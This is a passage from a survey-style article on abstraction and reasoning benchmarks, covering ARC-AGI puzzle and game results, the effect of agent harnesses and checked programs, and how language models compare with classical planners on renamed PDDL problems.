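| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5 | 78.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5 | 42.4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0 | 23.5 |

Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek model score equally well on ARC-AGI-1 but almost 18 points apart on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine several rules, so the lower-scoring model's difficulty with them resembles the failure of Lake and Baroni's network when two familiar operations were nested in a new way. The resemblance is limited, because the two puzzle sets also differ in other ways and the strongest models do nearly as well on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1.

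### Have the models practised on ARC?

A high score on hidden puzzles rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, but the model may still have been trained on many similar puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) found evidence of this when testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training. It believed that the public and hidden tasks were similar enough for this to help, but could not tell how much it helped or whether it was intentional.

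In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde argues that language models learn to solve ARC puzzles, not to reason abstractly. Models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 scored low on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared, which would be strange if they had acquired a general ability. Models without the later stages of training, in which laboratories teach them to reason, still scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. mvakde therefore suspects that the scores depend largely on how many synthetic ARC puzzles the later training contains.

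This is plausible but unproven, because it rests on guesses about what the laboratories do. In any case, Chen's system solved private, unpublished puzzles without internet access, so it must have worked out new rules from a few examples of each. It would be odd to disqualify a network for practising on similar puzzles, since meta-learning consists of such practice. But the practice weakens the comparison with people, because the members of the public who solved ARC-AGI-2 tasks had no training. It also leaves open how well the skill would carry over to puzzles in another format.

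The public evaluation tasks pose a separate problem because their answers are available online. The Decoder cites Poetiq's observation that many language models do considerably worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. A language model's score on public tasks is therefore weak evidence, though such a score can still be informative for a small network trained from scratch, because its developer controls all its data.

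### How far little data goes

Some researchers have stopped asking whether a system can solve ARC and ask how little it needs in order to do so. Liao and Gu took the most extreme position in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights. It starts from random values for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, so it learns nothing from other puzzles and involves no meta-learning. It looks for the shortest description of the grids it can see:

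$$\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{bits for an internal code } z} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(-\log_2 p_\theta(\text{known grids} \mid z)\big)}_{\text{bits for correcting the output}}$$

Another penalty keeps the weights simple. The hidden output grid adds nothing to this sum, so the network fills it in with whatever follows from the simplest description of the rest of the puzzle. This is close to searching for the shortest program, but it uses gradient descent instead of trying programs one by one.

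CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Liao and Gu built its inductive bias into the network's design. For example, the network treats colours as interchangeable, so it would have trouble representing a rule that sorts cells by colour number.

Other small networks train on about a thousand puzzles. One of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of 2025, drew attention for its two recurrent modules, a slow one meant to plan and a fast one that handled details. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025), ARC Prize tested the model's components and found that the hierarchy contributed little, since replacing it with a plain transformer of similar size gave about the same performance. Much of the score came from an outer loop in which the model repeatedly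 refines its previous result.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, kept the loop and dropped the hierarchy. It has one small network, a draft answer $y$ and a scratchpad $z$. For an input grid $x$, it repeats two updates up to 16 times:

$$z \leftarrow f_\theta(x, y, z) \;\; (n \text{ times}), \qquad y \leftarrow f_\theta(y, z)$$

Training corrects the draft after every round, so the network learns to improve bad answers as well as produce good ones. With 7 million weights, TRM reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and it won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

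mvakde's transformer makes one wonder whether the loop is necessary. It has eight layers and no recursion, and it trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, for a total of 67 cents including training. An earlier version, which mvakde, in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, describes, had 28 million weights and scored 27.5% for $2.

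The experiments that removed parts of the design are more informative than the price. This kind of network learns a separate vector for each puzzle to represent its rule. Training fits that vector to the puzzle's solved pairs while also fitting the weights that all puzzles share.

| Version of mvakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1, % |
|---|---|
| Complete | 44 |
| Without a vector for each puzzle | 24 |
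| Position code for a line of text instead of a grid | 24 |
| Separate training for each puzzle | 20 |

The last row best measures what the small network gains from other puzzles. Without them it scores the same as CompressARC, and with them its score more than doubles. The shared weights are meta-learned, test-time training then fits the vector and the weights to new pairs, and neither step is symbolic.

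The network used the solved pairs of the test puzzles but never the hidden outputs. Some critics said that mvakde had trained on the test, but ARC has always allowed this use of the solved pairs. Another objection, which mvakde accepts, is that the network trained on all the test puzzles together, whereas a person meets them one at a time. The 20% in the last row shows how much training on them together matters, though it overstates the effect because that version also had no training puzzles.

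mvakde argues that ARC Prize credited the loop too quickly. The equal scores do show that a network can reach 45% without one. They do not show that the loop is useless, because nobody has compared the two designs with the same data and the same amount of computation. TRM's successors have also improved. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 for a simplified version, and quotes 53.8% and 16.0% for a model called URM, which is twice as deep and trained for twice as long. mvakde also objects to the figure of 7 million weights for TRM, since the vectors for individual puzzles add more than 100 million others. That is a fair point, because a large table of vectors could store a good deal about each puzzle.

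ARC-AGI-2 remained very hard for networks of this size until 2026, when a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch without internet text, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. According to Faisal, this was one of the results of the 2026 competition. The score is more than four times TRM's and higher than the 24.03% with which NVARC won a year earlier, although NVARC's figure comes from the private tasks.

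### A solver without a network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a solver without a neural network that they built to find out how far explicit rules alone can go on ARC-AGI-2. It searches for programs by evolution, changing the best candidates so far and keeping the improvements. It favors programs that are short and make few errors on the solved pairs. Hand-written pattern-matchers use the grids to suggest which changes to try, a job that a trained network does in DreamCoder. AlexNot keeps many candidates and weighs their answers, much as a Bayesian learner would. In the falling-cells puzzle, such a solver could keep both the falling rule and the sorting rule as candidates.

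AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks, or 13.33%. This is far below the scores of 2026 systems but close to the third-place score in the 2025 competition. Each task takes 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's $0.20. People can also read every program it finds. The score is less reliable than one on hidden tasks, because anyone writing pattern-matchers can look at the public puzzles first. Case and Danger offer AlexNot as evidence that symbolic reasoning can be a cheap and readable part of a larger system, not as a reason to return to purely symbolic AI.

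AlexNot, a program-finding system, gets through all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, which leaves a network almost all of the twelve hours allowed. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, and the pair scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03%, but on the private tasks rather than the semi-private ones, so the gain is uncertain. Li and colleagues had found in 2024 that a network that writes programs and one that predicts grids fail on different puzzles, and the combined score fits that finding. AlexNot, however, learned nothing from data, and its designers supplied all of its biases by hand.

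## ARC games: learning the rules by acting

An ARC puzzle comes with solved examples that the solver has to explain. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, the solver also has to produce the examples. It consists of small games without instructions or a stated goal, so a player learns what a key does by pressing it, and every press counts towards the score. The best language model scored 0.5% at launch, and by November the best score was 100%. Strong players write down a game's rules as they discover them, often as a program, without being given a language for it.

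### The games

The organisers' technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a board of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Each game offers some or all of five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. After each action the player receives the new board, and nothing moves until the next action. A game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine mechanics the player has already met. In meta-learning terms, the early levels are the support set and the later ones are the queries, except that the player decides which examples to collect.

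Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. The games still vary in difficulty. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried one public game solved it, but only six of twelve solved another. There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each, which ARC Prize made harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

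The developers also tested whether two games were too alike. They compared the length of one program that solves both games with the combined length of two programs that each solve one, and treated the games as near-duplicates if the joint program was at most half as long. DreamCoder uses similar reasoning to choose which shared fragments to name, whereas the developers wanted to leave players few shared fragments to reuse.

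### Scoring a level

Suppose the typical person who completed a level needed $h$ actions and the model needed $a$. If the model was no faster than the person, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

With $h = 20$ and $a = 25$, the score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and with $a = 40$ it is 0.25. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human action count, so the lowest score for a completed level is 0.04. A level the model doesn't complete scores zero. A model that uses fewer actions than the human count earns a small bonus, which can offset extra actions on other levels of the same game but not an unfinished level.

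Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that plays four levels at human speed and fails the last gets 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The average person scores well below 100%, because the human baseline comes only from people who completed the level and squaring lowers the scores of slow players. OpenAI estimated from the recorded games that the average tester scored 48% on the public set (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

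### From 0.5% to 100%

Before the launch, ARC Prize ran a preview competition with three hidden games. The winner, a network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the boards it had seen. Both systems explored widely to find a winning board, without working out what the game was about.

The first language models that tried to work out the rules did badly. ARC Prize examined recorded games by two of them in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises the failures as mostly failures of abstraction. A model would identify what an action did in one place without forming a general rule, apply a rule from a familiar game that didn't fit, or pass a level without learning anything it could use in the next.

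The table gives the best scores on the semi-private games from the technical paper and ARC Prize's list of results.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score, % | What the model kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | its visible replies |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | its visible replies |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | its visible replies |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95 | its hidden reasoning as well |
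| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 | its hidden reasoning as well |

The last column complicates the comparison. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and runs its code. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives scores for the same model in both harnesses.

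| Reasoning effort | Own notes only, % | Reasoning preserved, % |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI had found the cause in July, when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, a limit that leaves room for at most 42 boards. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Summarising the history may matter as much as keeping the reasoning, since Astra's score rose by over 60 points even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should have been little hidden reasoning to keep.

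ARC Prize had reason to keep its harness plain, because a score obtained with a specialized harness partly reflects the work of the people who designed it. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. According to The Decoder, Chollet nevertheless accepted settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are open to every user, as long as settings and costs are reported. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

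In the like-for-like comparison, the best score roughly doubled, from 30.2% for Opus 5 to 62.7% for Astra. Preserving Astra's earlier reasoning accounted for the rest of the increase to 99.9%. With this setting and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human count on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 per game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for human testers.

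### Notes in an invented notation

Astra's notes show what it was trying to remember. In one game, coloured mechanisms lengthen and shorten, and Astra wrote this plan:

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The 8 and the 10 are colours, and the line lists changes to those two mechanisms in order. Another note gave the position of each operation's button, so Astra could turn each step of the plan into clicks. The plan describes the operations without mentioning particular cells, much as a program calls a function without repeating its contents. The Decoder reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had similarly translated tasks into algebraic notation and written its own equations for reflections.

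ARC Prize calls Astra's notation a shorthand, not a full programming language. Only the network can execute it, so nothing checks a line before Astra acts on it. The published examples appear to come from runs in which Astra relied on its own notes, the weaker of the two conditions. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning preserved in the 99.9% run, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it contains the same kind of symbols.

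### A program that predicts the next board

Other systems make the rules executable. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had language models write each game's mechanics as a program $P$ that predicts what an action will do:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1},\, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t,\, o_t,\, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current board, $a_t$ is the action and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next board. The program uses $z_t$ to store anything the board doesn't show, such as how often the player has pressed a key. A model plays a game by repeating four steps.

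1. It writes or revises the program.
2. The harness runs the program on every action taken so far and reports each prediction that differs from what happened.
3. The model names a target, and an ordinary search algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that reaches it inside the program. This costs no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and cancels the rest as soon as a prediction fails.

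The second step tests a program as program search does on an ARC puzzle, but against the record of play instead of the solved pairs, and the player can add to that record. Suppose a piece stands at position 3, and pressing "right" three times moves it to 4, then to 5, and then leaves it at 5. The program "right adds 1" fails on the third press. Two repairs fit the record: there may be a wall after 5, or the key may work only twice. Pressing "left" and then "right" distinguishes them, because the piece ends at 5 if there is a wall and at 4 if the key has stopped working. If the player would otherwise have matched a human count of ten actions, these two extra actions lower the level's score from 1 to 0.69, so a good player experiments only when the answer matters.

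Zeng and colleagues ran the same models on the 25 public games in Schema and in ordinary coding harnesses, where a model can keep notes and run code but has none of these four steps built in. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in the ordinary harnesses and 99.2% in Schema, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.4% and 86.1%. To find out which part of Schema helped, they removed one component at a time and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

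| Version | Score, % |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No check against past moves | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4 |

Individual games show how the search and the check during play help. In one level, the program had predicted all 252 earlier transitions correctly, but without the search, the model worked out its route by hand and used 233 actions instead of 65. In another, the model assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations. Without the check during play, it continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

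The most surprising result is in the last two rows of the table, where a program that nobody checked during play did slightly worse than a prose description. With only ten games, the gap may be chance, but it suggests that writing rules as code isn't enough by itself, and that a wrong program can mislead a model for longer than a vague description does.

*Memento 3* (2026) combines the two forms. Its agent keeps a rulebook, turns it into code and checks the code against the record. The agent cleared every level of the public games with 44% as many actions as humans used. The method also learned a model of Pong, and a controller based on that model won three games 21–0 without further calls to the language model.

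### Smaller models that write code

Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use a model like Astra. In June, Tufa Labs won the first of ARC Prize's interim awards with The Duck, built around an open model with 27 billion weights. As ARC Prize describes it, the system puts the game state into Python variables, and the model plays by running code in a session that stays open. The model can view the board as a picture, as characters or in enlarged sections. In the two runner-up systems, the model only chose the next moves.

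Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when it improvised its own. In the early ARC competitions, by contrast, the method consisted entirely of hand-written operations. Faisal reports that the team went on to win the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

Frieder's agent, the counterpart of the ARC-AGI-2 system that writes and tests programs, reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. It tests each guess about the rules with a few actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Its weights do not adapt to the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its input and files. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did well on ARC-AGI-2, scored 5.81% in ARC Prize's test on ARC-AGI-3. The models and the hidden games differ, but the 70-point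 gap suggests that a suitable harness matters a great deal for models of this class.

An agent can handle a long game by recording everything and searching the record. *PRO-LONG* (2026) writes every board, action and result to a log, which the model searches with text patterns or Python instead of reading it through. This remains practical for logs of more than 100,000 lines. Astra built tools for each game when ARC Prize tried it in this harness. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for handling combat, tracking the guards' patrols, and comparing its predictions with the board. *VISTA* (2026) also keeps the whole history, but as images. Its agent can look again at any part of any earlier board, and it reasons from the images without building a program.

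### One model with and without code

GPT-5.6 Sol has played the public games in enough settings for a rough comparison. All scores below are for its highest reasoning effort and come from three separate teams.

| Setting | Can run code | Score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | no | 13.3 |
| Reasoning kept, history summarised | no | 38.3 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | yes | 62.3 |
| Codex, told to keep the rules in words | yes | 96.0 |
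| Schema | yes | 96.7 |
| Codex, told to keep the rules as a checked program | yes | 98.8 |

Codex also keeps its reasoning and summarises long conversations, so the increase from 38.3% to 62.3% is the closest estimate here of the effect of code alone. It is about as large as the effect of better memory. The next increase is larger than either, and since both versions of Codex could run code and keep notes, it must come from the instructions, the handling of failed attempts or the limits on actions.

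The fourth and sixth rows come from Rodionov's study, the most careful test of whether a permanent program is necessary. All four of its agents could run Python. The first had to maintain a written description of the rules. The second also had to maintain a program, and the third also had to simplify that program regularly. The fourth was also told to check, after each change, that the program reproduced every recorded board exactly. The table leaves out the third agent.

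| Model and reasoning effort | Words, % | Program, % | Simplified and checked program, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 | | 98.8 |

The checked program won every time, but by 2 to 13 points, and it used 1.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the agent that kept its rules in words. An unchecked program helped clearly in only one of four cases, which agrees with the result from Schema. Changing the model made more difference than changing the form of the rules.

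Rodionov ran each game once per setting, and luck strongly affects the scores. On one game, the checked version scored 100% with a weaker setting of GPT-5.5 but 4.76% with the strongest. Part of the checked version's advantage may also come from the templates and helper programs that only it received.

### Learned symbols or checked programs

These results support two readings. The first is that abstraction comes from training and the symbols are its product. Nobody gave Astra a notation or told The Duck what objects to look for. Schema provides a place to write rules but contains no rules for any game. Astra achieved its near-perfect score on hidden games without code tools from ARC Prize. An agent that kept its rules in words finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than people.

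On the second reading, symbols help because a machine can execute and check them. A network that holds a rule only in its reasoning can misapply it, as Lake and Baroni's network misapplied two operations it had mastered separately. A program applies a rule the same way every time, and one wrong prediction shows that the rule needs revising. This would explain why Opus 4.8 nearly doubled its score in Schema, and why Tufa Labs' first entry beat similar systems that only chose moves. But code tools alone don't guarantee a high score. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with memory and code execution, scored 5.2% in May on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

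The first reading explains more of the evidence, because in every system a trained network proposes the rules, and a better network helps with any harness. The checks still help, especially when the network's proposals are often wrong or when it cannot reliably carry out a long plan on its own. For the strongest models, they now add at most a few points on these games and require several times as much computation.

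The evidence for both readings is limited. Most comparisons of harnesses use the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games were online, so they may have seen them in training. Rodionov hid the games' names from his agents, but a model could still recognise a board. The hidden games raise the same doubt as the earlier ARC puzzles, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much the models practised on similar ones.

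### Limits of the games

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence. Its games are deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same effect) and closed-ended (every level has a fixed way to win). ARC Prize notes that the real world is more complex and open-ended.

Both properties help a solver that writes programs. In a deterministic game, a single wrong prediction proves that the program is wrong or incomplete. If the game involved chance, even a correct program would sometimes fail this test, so the checker would need to use probabilities. DreamCoder had the same difficulty with noisy examples. A fixed way to win also gives the search a goal.

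ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Case and Danger already describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, and sketch how they might extend their solver, which uses no neural network, to that benchmark. They have not built that version, and a search that needs a target state would first need a way to choose one.

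## Planning problems with the names changed

In an ARC game, the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. In a classical planning problem, the player knows both from the start and only has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Programs called planners do this by search and treat names as arbitrary labels, so replacing every name with nonsense makes no difference to them. If the same change lowers a language model's score, the drop measures how much the model relied on familiar words.

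### Three blocks in PDDL

Researchers write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file, the domain, defines the actions, and another defines the particular task. In the domain Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time. Here is one of its four actions, followed by a task with three blocks:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
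  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))

(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

The hand can stack x on y only if it is holding x and y is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards x is on y, the hand is empty, and the facts marked `not` no longer hold. The other three actions take a block off another block (`unstack`), lift one from the table (`pick-up`) and put one on the table (`put-down`).

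At the start, c stands on a, and b is beside them. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. Putting b on c straight away achieves half of the goal but buries a under two blocks. The shortest plan has six actions:

```
unstack c a, put-down c, pick-up b, stack b c, pick-up a, stack a b
```

A planner starts from the initial state, tries every action whose precondition holds, and does the same from each state it reaches. Three blocks allow only 22 states, but ten allow more than 100 million, the same kind of growth that makes program search expensive. The planner therefore needs a heuristic, which estimates how many actions remain. The search algorithm A* always continues from the state with the smallest total

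$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of actions taken so far and $h(s)$ is the estimate. For blocks, $h$ could count two actions for each block that still has to move and one for a block in the hand. At the start all three blocks have to move (c too, because it is on a), so $h = 6$. Putting b on c uses two actions and leaves all three blocks to move, for a total of 8. Putting c on the table also uses two actions but leaves only a and b to move, for a total of 6, so A* continues from there. If a heuristic never overestimates, it is admissible, and A* is then certain to return a shortest plan. Planners can also derive heuristics from the PDDL alone, for example by ignoring all the `not` effects.

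*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* gives a set of substitute words for the block domain. "Pick-up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put-down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". The same action then looks like this:

```
(:action overcome
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (pain ?x) (province ?y))
  :effect (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony)
               (not (pain ?x)) (not (province ?y))))
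```

The shortest plan now begins "feast c a, succumb c", but it still has six steps, and every state has the same value of $h$ as before. This technique dates from 1998, when Drew McDermott put renamed domains into the International Planning Competition to check that the planners were general. People would probably find the renamed version harder too, so a lower score shows that a model depends on the words but doesn't show that it can't reason.

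### Early results

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 106 block problems written in PDDL, but only 3 when the words were replaced with misleading ones. On the 600 renamed problems in *PlanBench* (2022), it solved 26 with misleading words and 12 with random ones. Both papers attribute the models' successes on the original problems to pattern matching. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model trained on the original domain began to answer a renamed problem and then went back to the block vocabulary.

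Training models to reason in steps narrowed the gap. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 97.8% of the block problems in PlanBench and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Conventional models had solved almost none of the renamed problems, so o1 could evidently solve some of them from the rules alone.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 block problems five times, with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the predicate and action names replaced. It solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of them, respectively. With 40 problems, neighbouring scores are too close to tell apart, but the overall fall is probably real.

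Debnath and colleagues also compared episodic training with a symbolic heuristic. They trained a network to predict the length of the shortest plan, using up to 5,000 episodes from three planning domains. Each episode had a support set of 60 labelled problems and 30 queries. On three new domains, the network's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the true lengths. The heuristic, which ignores the `not` effects, reached 0.93 without any training, and a linear model given only the network's structural inputs reached 0.71. The network had little chance to learn what makes planning hard in general, because three training domains are a very narrow task distribution and plan lengths hardly varied in two of them.

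### Frontier models against planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, used much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks or 470 lift passengers. They took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new problems for each, 360 in total, so that the problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and its prompt included two solved examples from other domains. The models were compared with LAMA, a strong planner that looks for any valid plan, not necessarily the shortest. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GB of memory and had 30 minutes per problem. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan. The table shows the number of problems solved, with results for four of the eight domains.

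| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (45) | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Miconic, a lift (45) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers (45) | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Spanner (45) | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| All eight domains (360) | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA on the original problems but solved about a quarter fewer when the names changed. DeepSeek R1 went from 157 solved problems to 93. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost little overall and did better on the renamed blocks problems, perhaps because it wrote much longer reasoning when the names were uninformative.

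Results varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate, collecting spanners that can each tighten one nut. Picking up every spanner on the way solves every problem in the domain, but a planner without this rule may search through a huge number of plans that leave some behind. LAMA won easily on Rovers, where several vehicles have to share the work.

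Several of the models' valid plans had more than 500 steps. A single illegal step would have invalidated any of them, so the models must be extremely accurate on these problems. Lake and Baroni's network, by comparison, failed on phrases of more than eight words.

In the 2026 version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without tools, solved 245 of the 360 problems under their ordinary names, compared with 234 for the best planner. With the names replaced, it solved 231, practically level with the planner. Renaming reduced GPT-4's successes on simple block problems by 97%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on much harder ones by only 6%. The comparison does not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably widen the lead.

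### Proofs, impossible problems and cost

A language model can return an invalid plan, unlike a correctly written planner, which only applies actions whose preconditions hold. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) found that 46–64% of the plans that four older models wrote for solvable problems contained an illegal action, depending on the prompting method. This weakness is easy to fix, since an external validator such as VAL can reject invalid plans with very little computation.

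Checking that no plan exists is much harder. If the three-block task asked for a on b and b on a, a planner could prove the task impossible by visiting all 22 states and finding that none satisfies the goal. For larger problems, some planners produce certificates of unsolvability, which an independent program can check. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten impossible tasks among their 50, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck they had removed. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, none of which was trained for long reasoning, identified the task as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those successes came from a single task. They nearly always wrote a plan instead. In an earlier test, the reasoning model o1-preview identified 27% of impossible block problems as impossible. Current models may do much better, but a model's answer of "impossible"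 does not come with a proof, even when it is correct.

The same applies to shortest plans. VAL can confirm that a plan works, but proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter plan.

Corrêa and colleagues paid about $100 to run GPT-5 on both versions of their problems, or 14 cents an attempt, while LAMA used a single ordinary processor core. DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GB of graphics memory to run. The cost of running a model also recurs with every new problem.

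### Models that write for the solver

Allowing tools changes the comparison, because a model can hand the search to a planner. In *LLM+P* (2023), a language model translates a description in ordinary English into PDDL, a planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back. This produced optimal solutions for most of the benchmark problems, while the models alone failed to find even a workable plan for most of them. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), an agent writes the PDDL. The weak point is the translation, because if the model leaves out a rule, the planner will solve a different problem from the one described.

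A model can instead write the heuristic. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write several Python heuristics for each domain and kept the one that worked best on training problems. Search with these heuristics beat search with a standard general-purpose heuristic, even when that heuristic ran in much faster C++ code. Every plan was valid because the search built it from legal actions, but it was not guaranteed to be the shortest.

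Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, added that guarantee. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write both a heuristic and a proof that it never overestimates, in Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks proofs. For the lift domain, the heuristic was

$$h(s) = 2\,|W(s)| + |R(s)| + |F(s)|$$

where $W(s)$ is the set of waiting passengers, $R(s)$ the set of those riding, and $F(s)$ the set of floors the lift still has to visit. Each waiting passenger must get on and off, each riding passenger must get off, and every floor needs at least one move. With two people waiting, one riding and four floors to visit, at least $4 + 1 + 4 = 9$ actions remain.

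The proof has to establish two facts for every reachable state. The heuristic must be zero at any goal, and no action may lower it by more than the action's cost:

$$h(s) \le c(a) + h(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state after action $a$, and $c(a)$ is the action's cost. Each action in a plan can lower the estimate by at most its cost, and the estimate ends at zero, so its starting value can't exceed the total cost of the plan. The argument applies to problems of any size that pass the few automatic checks the proof depends on.

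The rival was Scorpion, a leading planner for shortest plans. Each planner had 300 seconds and 8 GB per problem.

| Problems | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains (900) | 221 | 281 |
| The same without Spanner (810) | 191 | 209 |
| Three new domains (270) | 51 | 67 |
| Competition problems larger than any in training (595) | 13 | 53 |

Spanner accounts for 42 of the 60 problems in LeanPlan's lead on the competition domains. In that domain, the model's heuristic detects when the worker has walked past too many spanners, and the search abandons that branch. Scorpion solved more problems than LeanPlan in four of the ten domains. The largest problems remain hard for every planner, and none solved more than 53 of 595 (9%).

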